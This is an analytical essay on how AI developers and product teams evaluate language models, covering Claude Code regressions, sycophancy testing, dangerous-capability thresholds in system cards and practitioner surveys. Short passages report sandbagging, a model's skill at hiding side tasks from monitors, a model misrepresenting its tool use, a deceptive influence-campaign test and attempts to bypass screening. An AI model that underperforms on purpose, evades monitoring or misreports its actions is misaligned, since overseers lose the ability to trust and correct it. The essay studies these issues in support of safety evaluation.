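| Old reasoning removed from sessions after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Length limit added to the model's standing instructions | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

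The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts. More reasoning usually gives better results, but it takes longer and uses up a customer's allowance faster. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen, and users complained. In Anthropic's evals, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much less delay on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and explained why in the product.

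Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on medium. The company eventually restored high effort as the default, and gave the newer Opus 4.7 an even higher one.

These evals had correctly shown that quality fell and speed rose. Anthropic misjudged how much quality its users would give up for speed, and harder or more relevant tasks would not necessarily have corrected that, because the team needed to know what users preferred. The complaints about freezing were a poor guide, because people who were happy to wait had no reason to write in. The tests may still have contributed to the mistake, since a slight loss on most tasks can coexist with a large loss on the rest, and programmers may care most about the difficult jobs where extra reasoning helps.

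The second change affected sessions that users resumed after a break. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so the model can refer to it when deciding what to do next. A temporary store, or cache, reduces the work of processing that history again, but it expires when the session is idle. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour, to avoid processing it all again. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again on every later turn. Claude kept working but increasingly lacked any record of why it had made its earlier choices. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits unusually fast.

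The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and staff who used the product every day. Two unrelated experiments helped hide it. One existed only inside the company, and the other, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Even after the complaints began, Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

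This was a gap in coverage, which neither fault describes well. The bug appeared only after a session had sat idle for an hour, so without that wait, neither a harder programming task nor a highly relevant one would have exposed it. Trials normally start from a clean environment, but a suite made only of fresh sessions cannot catch this kind of bug. The right test would hardly have involved the model. Code could simulate an idle hour, send several messages and check that each request still contained the earlier reasoning.

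Anthropic introduced the length limit with the release of Opus 4.7, which tended to write a lot. The instruction limited text between tool uses to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing found no regression. During the later investigation, Anthropic removed individual lines from the instructions to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evals. One eval showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

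The original suite was evidently too narrow. It may have had no tasks on which brevity does harm, which would mean it was only partly matched to the product's requirements. Or it may have had too few such tasks to detect so small a change, since by Miller's formula that can take nearly a thousand tasks. The company does not report how many tasks either suite contained.

It also doesn't give a margin of error for the 3%, which matters because only one of the broader evals showed the drop. If a team runs ten independent evals on an unchanged product, and each has a 2.5% chance of showing a false drop, there is a 22% chance that at least one will. A similar drop on two models makes chance a less likely explanation. Withdrawing one sentence also took little effort, so Anthropic didn't need conclusive evidence.

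Anthropic warns in its guide to evals that one-sided evals lead to one-sided improvement. For example, a team that tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. Claude Code's earliest evals included one for concision. An agent with a simple length limit would do well on such a test, so the suite also needs tasks that call for a long explanation.

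### Why the complaints were hard to confirm

The changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like random variation. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evals nor its own staff's use reproduced the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to making edits first. Anthropic's account does not confirm every detail of the audit, but the symptoms match the causes the company found.

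InfoQ also quotes a user who suspected that Anthropic had removed old reasoning mainly to save money, and mentions another who said that the length instruction was still in place after its announced removal. Neither claim is well established, but they show why it is risky to rely on a developer's own account of both what caused a failure and when it was fixed.

Anthropic's earlier *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes a similar experience, in which three server faults made Claude's answers worse. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. At first it affected 0.8% of them, so even if every one of those requests had failed, the average score on a random sample would have fallen by less than a point. But once a customer's request had gone to the wrong server, the next ones were likely to go there too, so a few customers could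 get many bad answers while the average barely changed.

The share of misrouted requests later reached 16% in the worst hour, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The evaluations still did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and completes the task. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its live systems.

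The new problems in 2026 arose in Claude Code's own software, where better checks on the servers would not have found them, so they don't prove that these remedies failed. But six months after publicly promising to improve its evals, the company still had to learn from its users that its product had got worse.

### A better model that looked no better

A faulty suite can also lead a team to reject an improvement. Qodo's one-shot coding problems, for example, at first failed to show the gains of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic presents this as saturation but gives no scores from the old or new tests. Without them, we can't tell whether the old problems were so easy that earlier models already solved nearly all of them, or whether scores had room to rise but didn't because the problems tested the wrong skill.

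Qodo's business makes the second explanation at least plausible. Anthropic's *Qodo helps developers ship quality code faster with Claude*, a promotional page about the company, says Qodo reviews a million proposed code changes every quarter. Reviewing a change to a large program is quite different from solving a self-contained problem in one go.

Zencoder's *20k bug that changed evals* reports a similar result. The models it tested scored about the same on well-specified tasks. On a different set, the gap between the best and worst more than doubled and the order changed, with GPT-5.2 ahead of its specialised programming version. Zencoder prefers the second ranking because it agrees better with what developers say on social media. That is weak support, since a company can usually find opinions online that match its results. The larger gap is better evidence that the first set was too easy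 for choosing between these models, though it doesn't show which set is closer to the work of Zencoder's customers.

Companies probably reject good versions by mistake more often than published cases suggest. Users complain about a bad release, but when a company rejects a good version, they never find out what they missed, and the team may not either. Qodo noticed its mistake because other information suggested that the model was better than its score.

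### What the companies changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process. The April failure called for both changes, because a new test would have been little use if the company could still overrule it when users liked the model in an A/B test. Outsiders can't easily check whether a tester's doubts have ever stopped a release, although they can check that the tests exist.

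In August 2025, after people complained that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI made it friendlier, with more phrases such as "good question". Internal tests showed no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, though whether "good question" counts as flattery depends on the grader's definition. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot. In April, emotional reliance had still been a research topic outside the release process.

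Anthropic concentrated on how it releases changes. It said it would run a broad suite on each model whenever it changed Claude Code's standing instructions, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. More of its staff would use the same version as customers, which should make it harder for an internal experiment to hide a bug. Anthropic would hold changes that might reduce intelligence for a waiting period, then release them gradually. A gradual release can reveal an unpopular trade-off, such as the lower effort setting, if someone compares the users who have the change with those who don't.

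Another remedy is to write tests for every part of a specification. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that test 225 important clauses of OpenAI's Model Spec. A second model compares each answer with the Spec and a short note on what compliance means in that case. It rates the answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median rating is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Some of the difference may reflect changes to the Spec since OpenAI trained GPT-4o.

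The suite covers many clauses but averages only 2.6 conversations for each. If a model passes three independent tests of a clause, its failure rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that the suite gives a low-resolution picture and that its conversations are simple, everyday ones. It provides some test of the clauses it covers, which sycophancy lacked in April 2025, but a team would need many more cases to know how reliably a model follows any one clause.

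It also cannot cover a requirement that nobody has thought to write down. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that no drop in an eval score revealed the problem. A single mention was harmless, and the habit became obvious only as it grew over several versions. A careful reader of the specification could have been expected to test for sycophancy in advance, but not for this habit.

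OpenAI has begun to replay real conversations to look for problems of that kind. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method. The company takes recent conversations from users who allow it, removes identifying details and deletes the old model's reply. The candidate model then writes a new reply. Automated graders count known kinds of bad behaviour in the new replies, and other software searches them for unfamiliar kinds.

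OpenAI replayed about 1.3 million conversations to test whether this could predict how often its models would behave badly after release. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before the release and compared them with what happened afterwards. Across all the releases it studied, the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. The worst errors were closer to a factor of ten. When a behaviour became much more or less common after a release, the replayed conversations predicted the change better than OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. OpenAI found only in retrospect that the replayed conversations would also have revealed a new fault in GPT-5.1, which used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

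The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, and past conversations may not resemble how people will use a more capable model. Realistic conversations also still need a good grader. If the graders in April 2025 had not checked for sycophancy, HH could have replied to a million real messages and still seemed fine, unless the open-ended search had found the sycophancy.

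The shop could replay its own past refund conversations, as long as it replaced the refund tool with an imitation that moves no money. OpenAI did something similar for programming agents by having another model simulate the tools. When the simulating model had access to the original records and code, a model trying to tell simulated runs from real ones did little better than chance. But OpenAI replays only one reply at a time. If the new version asks for proof of identity where the old one paid, the stored conversation contains no answer from the customer, and the shop will need a simulated customer to find out what happens next.

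## Easy tests when the requirement is that a dangerous ability be absent

The shop wants to know whether its assistant can do a job. The companies that build the underlying models also have to find out whether a model can do things almost nobody wants it to do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. A general capability test is the right way to check that such an ability is absent, and an easy test can be better than a hard one.

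These requirements come from the developers' safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Each policy defines thresholds, which are dangerous levels of ability, and calls for stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. A developer usually reports the test results in a system card, a document it publishes with the model.

### From a threshold to a score

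Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes how the company tests for this.

Nobody can safely test the whole ability, so Anthropic uses proxy tasks that each test something the ability requires, such as knowledge of virology, and sets a threshold score for each task. A model that lacks a necessary part of the ability lacks the whole, so a score well below the threshold is evidence that the ability is absent. A score above the threshold shows only that the model has that part.

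The strength of this evidence depends on the difficulty of the task. Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that there is a 10% chance its model has the dangerous ability. Bayes' rule then gives the chance after the test (all the figures are invented):

| Test | Passes if it has the ability | Passes if it lacks the ability | Chance of the ability after a fail | Chance of the ability after a pass |
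|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 98% | 50% | 0.4% | 18% |
| Same test, after models have improved in general | 98% | 95% | 4% | 10% |
| Hard test | 60% | 5% | 4% | 57% |

A model that fails the easy test almost certainly lacks the dangerous ability. Failing the hard test is much less reassuring, because a model could have the ability and still fail. But if harmless models also pass the easy test, a pass doesn't change the developer's initial estimate of a 10% chance that the model has the ability. A full score also can't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test, just as a primary-school arithmetic paper might not distinguish a bright ten-year-old from a professor of mathematics.

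A test can no longer rule out a dangerous ability once models score above the threshold set for it, which can happen long before they reach the maximum score. On a set of virology questions with images, experts averaged 0.221 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. The test therefore can't show that Mythos 5.1 knows less than an expert, though it can still be used to compare models.

### Tests that Claude has outgrown

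By September 2026, Mythos 5.1 had passed the marks on many of Anthropic's tests:

| What the test measures | Mark | Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks (two) | above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 | May have the CB-1 ability |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221 | 0.58 | May have the CB-1 ability |
| Evading safety checks on DNA orders | all 10 cases | 1 of 10 | Doubtful test, to be dropped |
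| Running a simulated influence campaign (two scenarios) | a range of scores, out of 32 | 29.5 and 28.5 | Saturated and inconclusive |
| Automated AI research tasks | highest human score | not run | Recent models had already passed it |
| Diagnosing real engineering problems at Anthropic | 85% | below the mark | Cannot fully replace research staff |

Months earlier, the virology tasks were already too easy to rule out a dangerous ability. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on them in April. Mythos 5.1 is a more capable model overall, but it did no better on one task and worse on the other.

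The influence test has both of the faults that can weaken a product team's suite. Anthropic classes a model as Tier 2, its higher level of concern, if the model can run a deceptive campaign with less than 10% human oversight, win people's trust, and lastingly change their beliefs without their noticing. The test used a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training. Its scores fell in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but they were also close to the maximum, so the test no longer clearly separates models near the threshold. A harder simulation would fix that, but it wouldn't fix the second problem, which is that Claude simulated the targets, and a campaign that persuades Claude might not persuade people.

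Anthropic concluded that the model had not conclusively passed Tier 2. That changes the burden of proof, because if safety depends on showing that an ability is absent, an inconclusive result is not enough. Anthropic applies this stricter standard to CB-1, where it treats the model as having the ability because it cannot be confident that the ability is absent.

A low score can also be uninformative, as in the DNA test. Anthropic puts little weight on the result of one case out of ten, which would normally be reassuring, because it says the automatic grader may reject approaches that would work and accept some that would not.

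### Trials with people

A second biological and chemical threshold, CB-2, covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 does not reach it, mainly because of what experts found when they worked with the model.

The experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The median rating among biologists was 2. Two chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it 4. This disagreement suggests that a small panel's rating could depend a good deal on who is on the panel.

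In another exercise, five teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell which teams these were, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists had largely made up for their lack of expertise.

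This seems to point towards CB-2, which is about replacing scarce experts. But the task was defensive, and five teams are too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if the two specialist teams had taken the top two places, that would happen by chance one time in ten. Anthropic gives more weight to the weaknesses that reviewers found. The model rarely produced new ideas, accepted a user's framing instead of challenging it, and sometimes misreported the findings of published papers. People without the right expertise were less likely to catch its mistakes.

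*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of the next system card, quotes results from a larger exercise in November. Graders estimated that teams using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without it, compared with 8.4 days for teams using the earlier Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Days of work saved is a useful measure because it has no maximum, so a better model can always score higher, but it relies on graders' guesses about work that nobody did.

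### Surveys and daily use

Anthropic also has a threshold for automating AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automating research dramatically speeds up AI progress.

By February 2026, models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to assess Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the survey in detail. The survey's main question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the survey would have looked unanimous even if every respondent had put the chance at 40%.

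Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and four then chose the lowest answer, while one never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but noted that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result. Anthropic also told employees, in the survey's title and introduction, that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached the threshold. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

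For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's daily experience, in which the model did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. It also used a new test, CoBench, in which the model gets Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages as they stood at a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored less, so the test can still be used to rule out the ability.

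METR also tested Mythos 5.1 before its release. The model was very good at a contest to train a small language model quickly, where it could constantly measure its progress. It did worse than experts at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) reached a similar but uncertain conclusion about Mythos 5.2, which it considered substantially better at tasks with checkable answers.

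Whether AI has dramatically sped up research is harder to decide. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI, and had not seen one by September. Mowshowitz reports that METR later put the speed-up at about 1.9 times, and possibly as high as 3. Since that range includes a doubling, the evidence cannot show that Anthropic was below its limit. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

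Outsiders can't easily check these judgements. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

### Safeguards as a precaution

A developer can avoid some of these arguments by assuming the model has the ability and adding the safeguards. Anthropic does this for CB-1. Its protections include software that screens conversations as they happen, limits on who can bypass that software, and security against theft of the model. For Mythos 5.1, it also kept extra restrictions on biology research it had introduced for Mythos 5, even though it judged neither model had reached CB-2.

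Sometimes a model clearly has the dangerous ability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity ability in its Preparedness Framework. It reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting known software flaws. The case for releasing Astra did not depend on a low score, since OpenAI had already accepted that the model had the ability.

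The requirement is now that the safeguards work. When someone asks Fable 5.1 for help that its screening software flags as a cyberattack, an older and weaker model usually answers instead. Anthropic then needs difficult tests again, to find out whether attackers can get round the screening. A thousand blocked requests are weak evidence that the screening works if none came from a skilled attacker. Likewise, once the shop's $100 limit is built into the refund tool, the limit needs testing instead of the model.

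### Judgement without a stated limit

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides how it feels about the result, which makes decisions about these thresholds ultimately "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz accepts the decision on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 and thinks most such decisions are good, but wants to know what higher number would have changed it. If each model is only slightly better than the last, a company could approve each one without noticing that the total change is large.

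Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records changes to the thresholds for both AI research and new weapons since the previous report. The new definitions may well be better, but when the tests, the experts and the threshold all change, it is hard to tell whether a model is safer or the company is applying a different standard.

Anthropic admits that it relies on judgement. It argues that automated tests are necessary but not sufficient, because they cover limited tasks and can miss improvements in general ability that make biological research more productive. It also says it is less confident about AI research than it was, partly because its most concrete tests are saturated. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, and describes a plan to give outside evaluators access similar to what the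 company's own risk teams have.

The defence is partly reasonable, because expert judgement is better evidence than a test that every recent model passes. But the defence does not explain why Anthropic could not say in advance which findings would change its mind, as it did with the 85% mark on CoBench. METR's advice on the staff survey would also help. It recommends a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an answer for chances below 1% or a space where people can write any percentage.

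### When a low score is misleading

This reasoning assumes that a model with the dangerous ability would pass the easy test. It might fail if the testers haven't brought out what it can do, a problem called weak elicitation. Suppose poor instructions or tools make such a model fail 30% of the time instead of 2%. In the invented example, a model that fails the test would then have a 6% chance of having the ability, up from 0.4% and not far below the developer's initial estimate of 10%.

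A model can appear to lack a dangerous ability because it refuses the test. The ordinary version of Mythos 5.1 refused to take part in the influence test, while the version with reduced safety training scored close to the maximum. A developer that tested only the ordinary version could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability. But removing the refusals can cause other problems. Anthropic suspects that some weaknesses found by its biology experts were worse in the altered model they used, which modestly lowers its confidence in the CB-2 decision.

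Test results also depend on how much time and information a model gets. In a test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic first gave each model two hours of tool use and a million tokens, then 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so its first result understated what it could do with more help. For ExploitBench, Anthropic ran one set of trials with software that prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5's score with the first scaffold was likewise well below what it could do.

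Weak elicitation is a greater problem here than in product testing. If the shop gets poor results because its instructions are bad, its customers will get the same poor results, so the test is accurate for that version of the product. But people trying to misuse a model can write better instructions than the testers did, or build better tools months after its release. The score therefore needs to be well below the danger threshold, and the developer should test again when the available tools improve.

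A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no cases of it. However, the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

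## What teams report doing, and whether requirements can be written first

Most teams build on another company's model and have too little time and money to test their products as thoroughly as Anthropic and OpenAI test their models. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed several hundred people who build such products to find out how they decide whether a product is good enough.

### Benchmarks as a first filter

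Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Their products included medical dictation, legal research and voice control for cars, and their employers ranged from tiny start-ups to Fortune 500 companies. None of the practitioners reported running a full general benchmark suite, such as MMLU, to evaluate a product in use. One software engineer called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for this purpose, but several practitioners looked at public leaderboards when choosing a model to start with.

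Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, found a similar pattern in September 2024 interviews with 19 people in the United States, of whom eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. A low score was more likely to stop a model than a high score was to get it released. One research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. In academia, a better score could be enough to get a paper published. But a scientist on the product side got nervous whenever colleagues argued that a model was fit to launch because of a benchmark result, and a software developer had never seen anyone make a launch decision that way.

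It makes sense to treat low and high scores differently, because a model that can't follow simple instructions will probably handle refunds badly, but a model that can follow them may still send a refund to an impostor.

The interviews were less uniform than these remarks suggest. When the researchers labelled passages by theme, including those from academics, they marked 10 in which a benchmark result led directly to a decision, 14 in which it influenced one and 2 in which it had no effect. People who worked on speech recognition were fairly happy with their benchmarks, which count the words a system gets wrong, because that is close to what their users care about. The product teams' main complaint was therefore that benchmarks didn't match what their users needed, and many had the same complaint about tests their own companies had written.

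### How much people check by hand

In an earlier study at Microsoft, *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people and then ran a survey that drew 332 responses, 182 of them to the part about language models. In that part, 46.5% agreed that teams chose their metrics ad hoc, 31.2% agreed that teams used common metrics without considering whether they suited the product, and 49.7% saw a large gap between results in testing and results in use.

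The survey also found that 76.6% of respondents did manual testing. Van der Maden and colleagues cite this figure as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing, which is a different and much stronger claim.

One Microsoft interviewee complained that engineers treated evals like ordinary software tests, all of which have to pass. The interviewee considered 63 failures on a benchmark acceptable because they showed the system's limits. A team that wants every test to pass will be tempted to drop the ones that fail, which could well leave the suite too easy.

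Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents at many organisations in a more recent paper, *Measuring Agents in Production*. They interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses during 2025, then concentrated on the 86 responses about agents already in production or pilot use. They report that 74% relied on people to evaluate the agent's work.

Only 31 people answered that question, so the 74% is 23 people, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from 57% to 86%. Pan and colleagues describe these agents as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could tick several methods, and 52% ticked grading by a model and 42% ticked fixed rules. The answers show that human checking was common, but not that it was the main method. They also combine experts who mark test answers before a release, which evaluates a version of the product, with engineers who approve each of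 an agent's suggestions, which protects users from its mistakes. A team can't learn from those approvals alone whether the next version is better.

Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs and relied instead on A/B tests, users' comments and monitoring. Some worked in regulated fields with no public data, where building a test set took months of expert labour. Others customised the agent so heavily for each client that no single set would work for all of them. Mistakes by an AI agent for insurance might be noticed only when a patient's approval was delayed or the company lost money. The other five teams had built their own sets, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. The usual weakness in these cases was therefore the lack of any suite, rather than a suite that was too easy or mismatched to the product.

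### What the samples cannot show

Some product teams may run full benchmark suites. Even if the 19 practitioners in the 2025 interviews had been a random sample, up to 15% of such teams could be running them. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences. Hardy and colleagues recruited in much the same way.

The Microsoft survey went to 12,878 people, and fewer than 3% replied. Those who did may have been unusually interested in testing or unusually frustrated by it. Pan and colleagues advertised their survey partly at events run by their own university. They also studied only agents that had reached users. Failed projects may have checked by hand just as much, so the study can't show whether doing so helped the others succeed.

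All four studies rely on what people said about their own work. None reports how many tasks in the teams' suites were passed by nearly every version, or how many of the product's requirements had no test, so they don't show how common either fault is. They are much better evidence of why teams work as they do. The newest answers date from autumn 2025, and better models may have made test suites easier to write since then.

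### Ready-made scores and single figures

A team can avoid general benchmarks and still have a requirement mismatch. Many software libraries for evaluation include scores for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence that a team can use without writing any tests. *Should I use "ready-to-use" evaluation metrics?* (2025) advises against relying on them, because a good score on an abstract quality doesn't mean that the product works and can give a team false confidence. An assistant that paid $400 to a stranger might still score very well for helpfulness. The same page accepts these scores only as a way to find unusual conversations for a person to read.

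AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, summarises a 2025 talk about a product that failed in this way. Its evaluator scored the relevance of the material the system retrieved and of its answers. The results in testing looked reassuring, but users complained after the launch. Although relevance was what users wanted, the evaluator had given too much weight to matching keywords and too little to whether an item met the user's request.

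Teams also choose metrics because other people in the company can understand them. A data scientist interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues reported a single F1 score for a content moderation product, so that colleagues would have one number to follow. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged cases that deserved a flag, with recall (R), the share of deserving cases that the system flagged:

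F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the shop scored its identity check by F1. A version that catches 72% of impostors and is right about 95% of the people it flags would score 0.82. So would a version that catches 95% of impostors and is right about 72% of the people it flags. The shop would pay 28 of every 100 impostors with the first version and five with the second.

Another participant, who worked on case management software, discovered in a meeting that designers, product managers and engineers meant different things by "quality". They settled on "groundedness", meaning whether the customer's documents supported the answer, because the product managers understood that idea best. Nobody would say what the company should do if the score was 0.5. Groundedness is a real requirement for the shop, which wants its assistant to state only what is on the policy page, but a groundedness score doesn't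 measure whether the assistant paid the right person.

hamel.dev suggests a simpler figure for managers, the share of cases that pass every check. If the shop's assistant meets each of its five requirements 95% of the time, and the failures are unrelated, the average is 95% but only 77% of cases pass everything. The site also suggests calculating a separate figure for the checks that should block a release, so that good manners can't make up for a missing identity check.

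### Whether to write the tests first

A suite that tests the wrong things usually needs new tasks, and practitioners disagree about where these should come from. Anthropic's engineers recommend writing evals before the product can pass them. Two engineers can read the same specification and expect the product to handle an unusual case differently, and writing a test forces them to settle the question. Requirements are easy to turn into tests at the start of a project, but a team that waits may have to infer them from the running product. Anthropic also often builds features that work "well enough" for now, betting that models will improve within a few months. If the tests already exist, it can quickly check whether a new model improves a feature.

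One participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study took a similar approach. The participant started from outcomes the team wanted to prevent and kept a matrix that linked every test to a requirement. When a test failed, the team knew which requirement the product had broken. Finding the cause could still take many more tests, because the fault might lie in a combination of the model, the search software and other parts.

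Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar say in their answers on hamel.dev that teams should generally not write evals before features. A language model can fail in endless ways, so a team that guesses at failures will waste effort on problems that never occur and miss the ones that do. They recommend starting with error analysis. Somebody who knows the users reads about 100 varied conversations, at least the first 30 without a model's help, and notes anything that looks wrong. The reader stops when more conversations reveal nothing new. The team groups the notes into types of failure, counts them and builds tests for the important ones.

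Husain and Shankar also think that if a detailed marking scheme is written too early, reviewers may check only what it lists and overlook everything else. In their example, a support agent follows the policy by passing refund requests to a person, and the reviewer realises how frustrating this is for the customer only after reading several conversations.

Van der Maden and colleagues found that 12 of their 19 participants began with informal vibe checks. They argue that these checks are a necessary response to products whose answers vary and often have no single correct version, whereas earlier researchers had treated them as a stopgap until better metrics came along. They also argue that researchers should help teams do vibe checks more systematically instead of trying to replace them. One participant kept a list of what made an answer feel good or bad and turned the items into criteria.

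The GPT-4o update of April 2025 supports this view, because staff sensed a problem that no test measured. But the interviews show that people rely on informal judgement, not that it is accurate. One team saw nothing wrong with its chatbot's tone until a young Black woman tried it and found it patronising. A developer's impression may be a poor guide to how other people will react to the product.

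Nobody in this dispute offers a controlled comparison of teams that worked in different ways. The advice comes from experience, and both Anthropic and hamel.dev have a commercial interest in evals. A team with a good suite can switch quickly to Anthropic's next model, and Husain and Shankar teach a course on evals.

Their advice also differs less than it seems to. Anthropic suggests drawing a team's first tasks from real failures. Husain and Shankar make an exception for constraints that are clear in advance, such as never mentioning a competitor, and most of the shop's five requirements are like that. Van der Maden and colleagues want teams to consider likely failures, and how to detect them, from the start of the design.

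A random sample of conversations will usually reveal common failures but can easily miss rare ones. If 5% of conversations contain a failure, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one. If impostors turn up in one refund conversation in 500, as in the earlier example, there is only an 18% chance of finding one in 100 refund conversations. Husain and Shankar recommend searching for rare failures, but someone has to think of them first. The shop has good reason to write its impostor tests before launch. Reading conversations is a better way to find out that customers keep sending photographs the assistant can't open, which nobody would have put in a specification.

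### When criteria change during grading

The most serious objection to writing requirements first comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), which presents EvalGen, a program that helps people create graders. A language model suggests criteria, which the user can change, and then writes several possible graders for each. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. The program keeps the graders that best match those marks, based on how many bad outputs they catch and how many good ones they wrongly fail.

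Nine practitioners who used language models in their work tried it. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also worked out their criteria by grading. Even those who graded some outputs before writing any criteria kept refining their criteria afterward, and some changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and conclude that people can't completely determine their criteria before judging any outputs.

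The evidence for the effect is persuasive but narrow. To avoid confidentiality problems, the researchers gave participants a task adapted from a real product rather than their own. Some of the drift may have come from participants getting to know an unfamiliar task. A company that has handled refunds for ten years would presumably start with firmer views.

The word "completely" also matters. Reading transcripts is unlikely to persuade the shop to drop its $100 limit, but it might show that the limit doesn't make clear whether two broken $60 kettles count as one claim or two. The rule that the assistant may state only what is on the policy page would, taken literally, stop it from saying sorry about a broken kettle, so the shop would have to limit the rule to statements about policy. The shop might also add a requirement that customers shouldn't have to repeat their story when the assistant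 passes them to a person. The first versions of the requirements would still be useful, because they would give reviewers something definite to disagree with.

Criteria drift is a bigger problem for qualities such as tone. The team with the patronising chatbot could have written "must not be patronising" on the first day and still not known which replies broke the rule. For requirements like that, a team needs examples, and reactions from people unlike its own members, before it can write a useful test.

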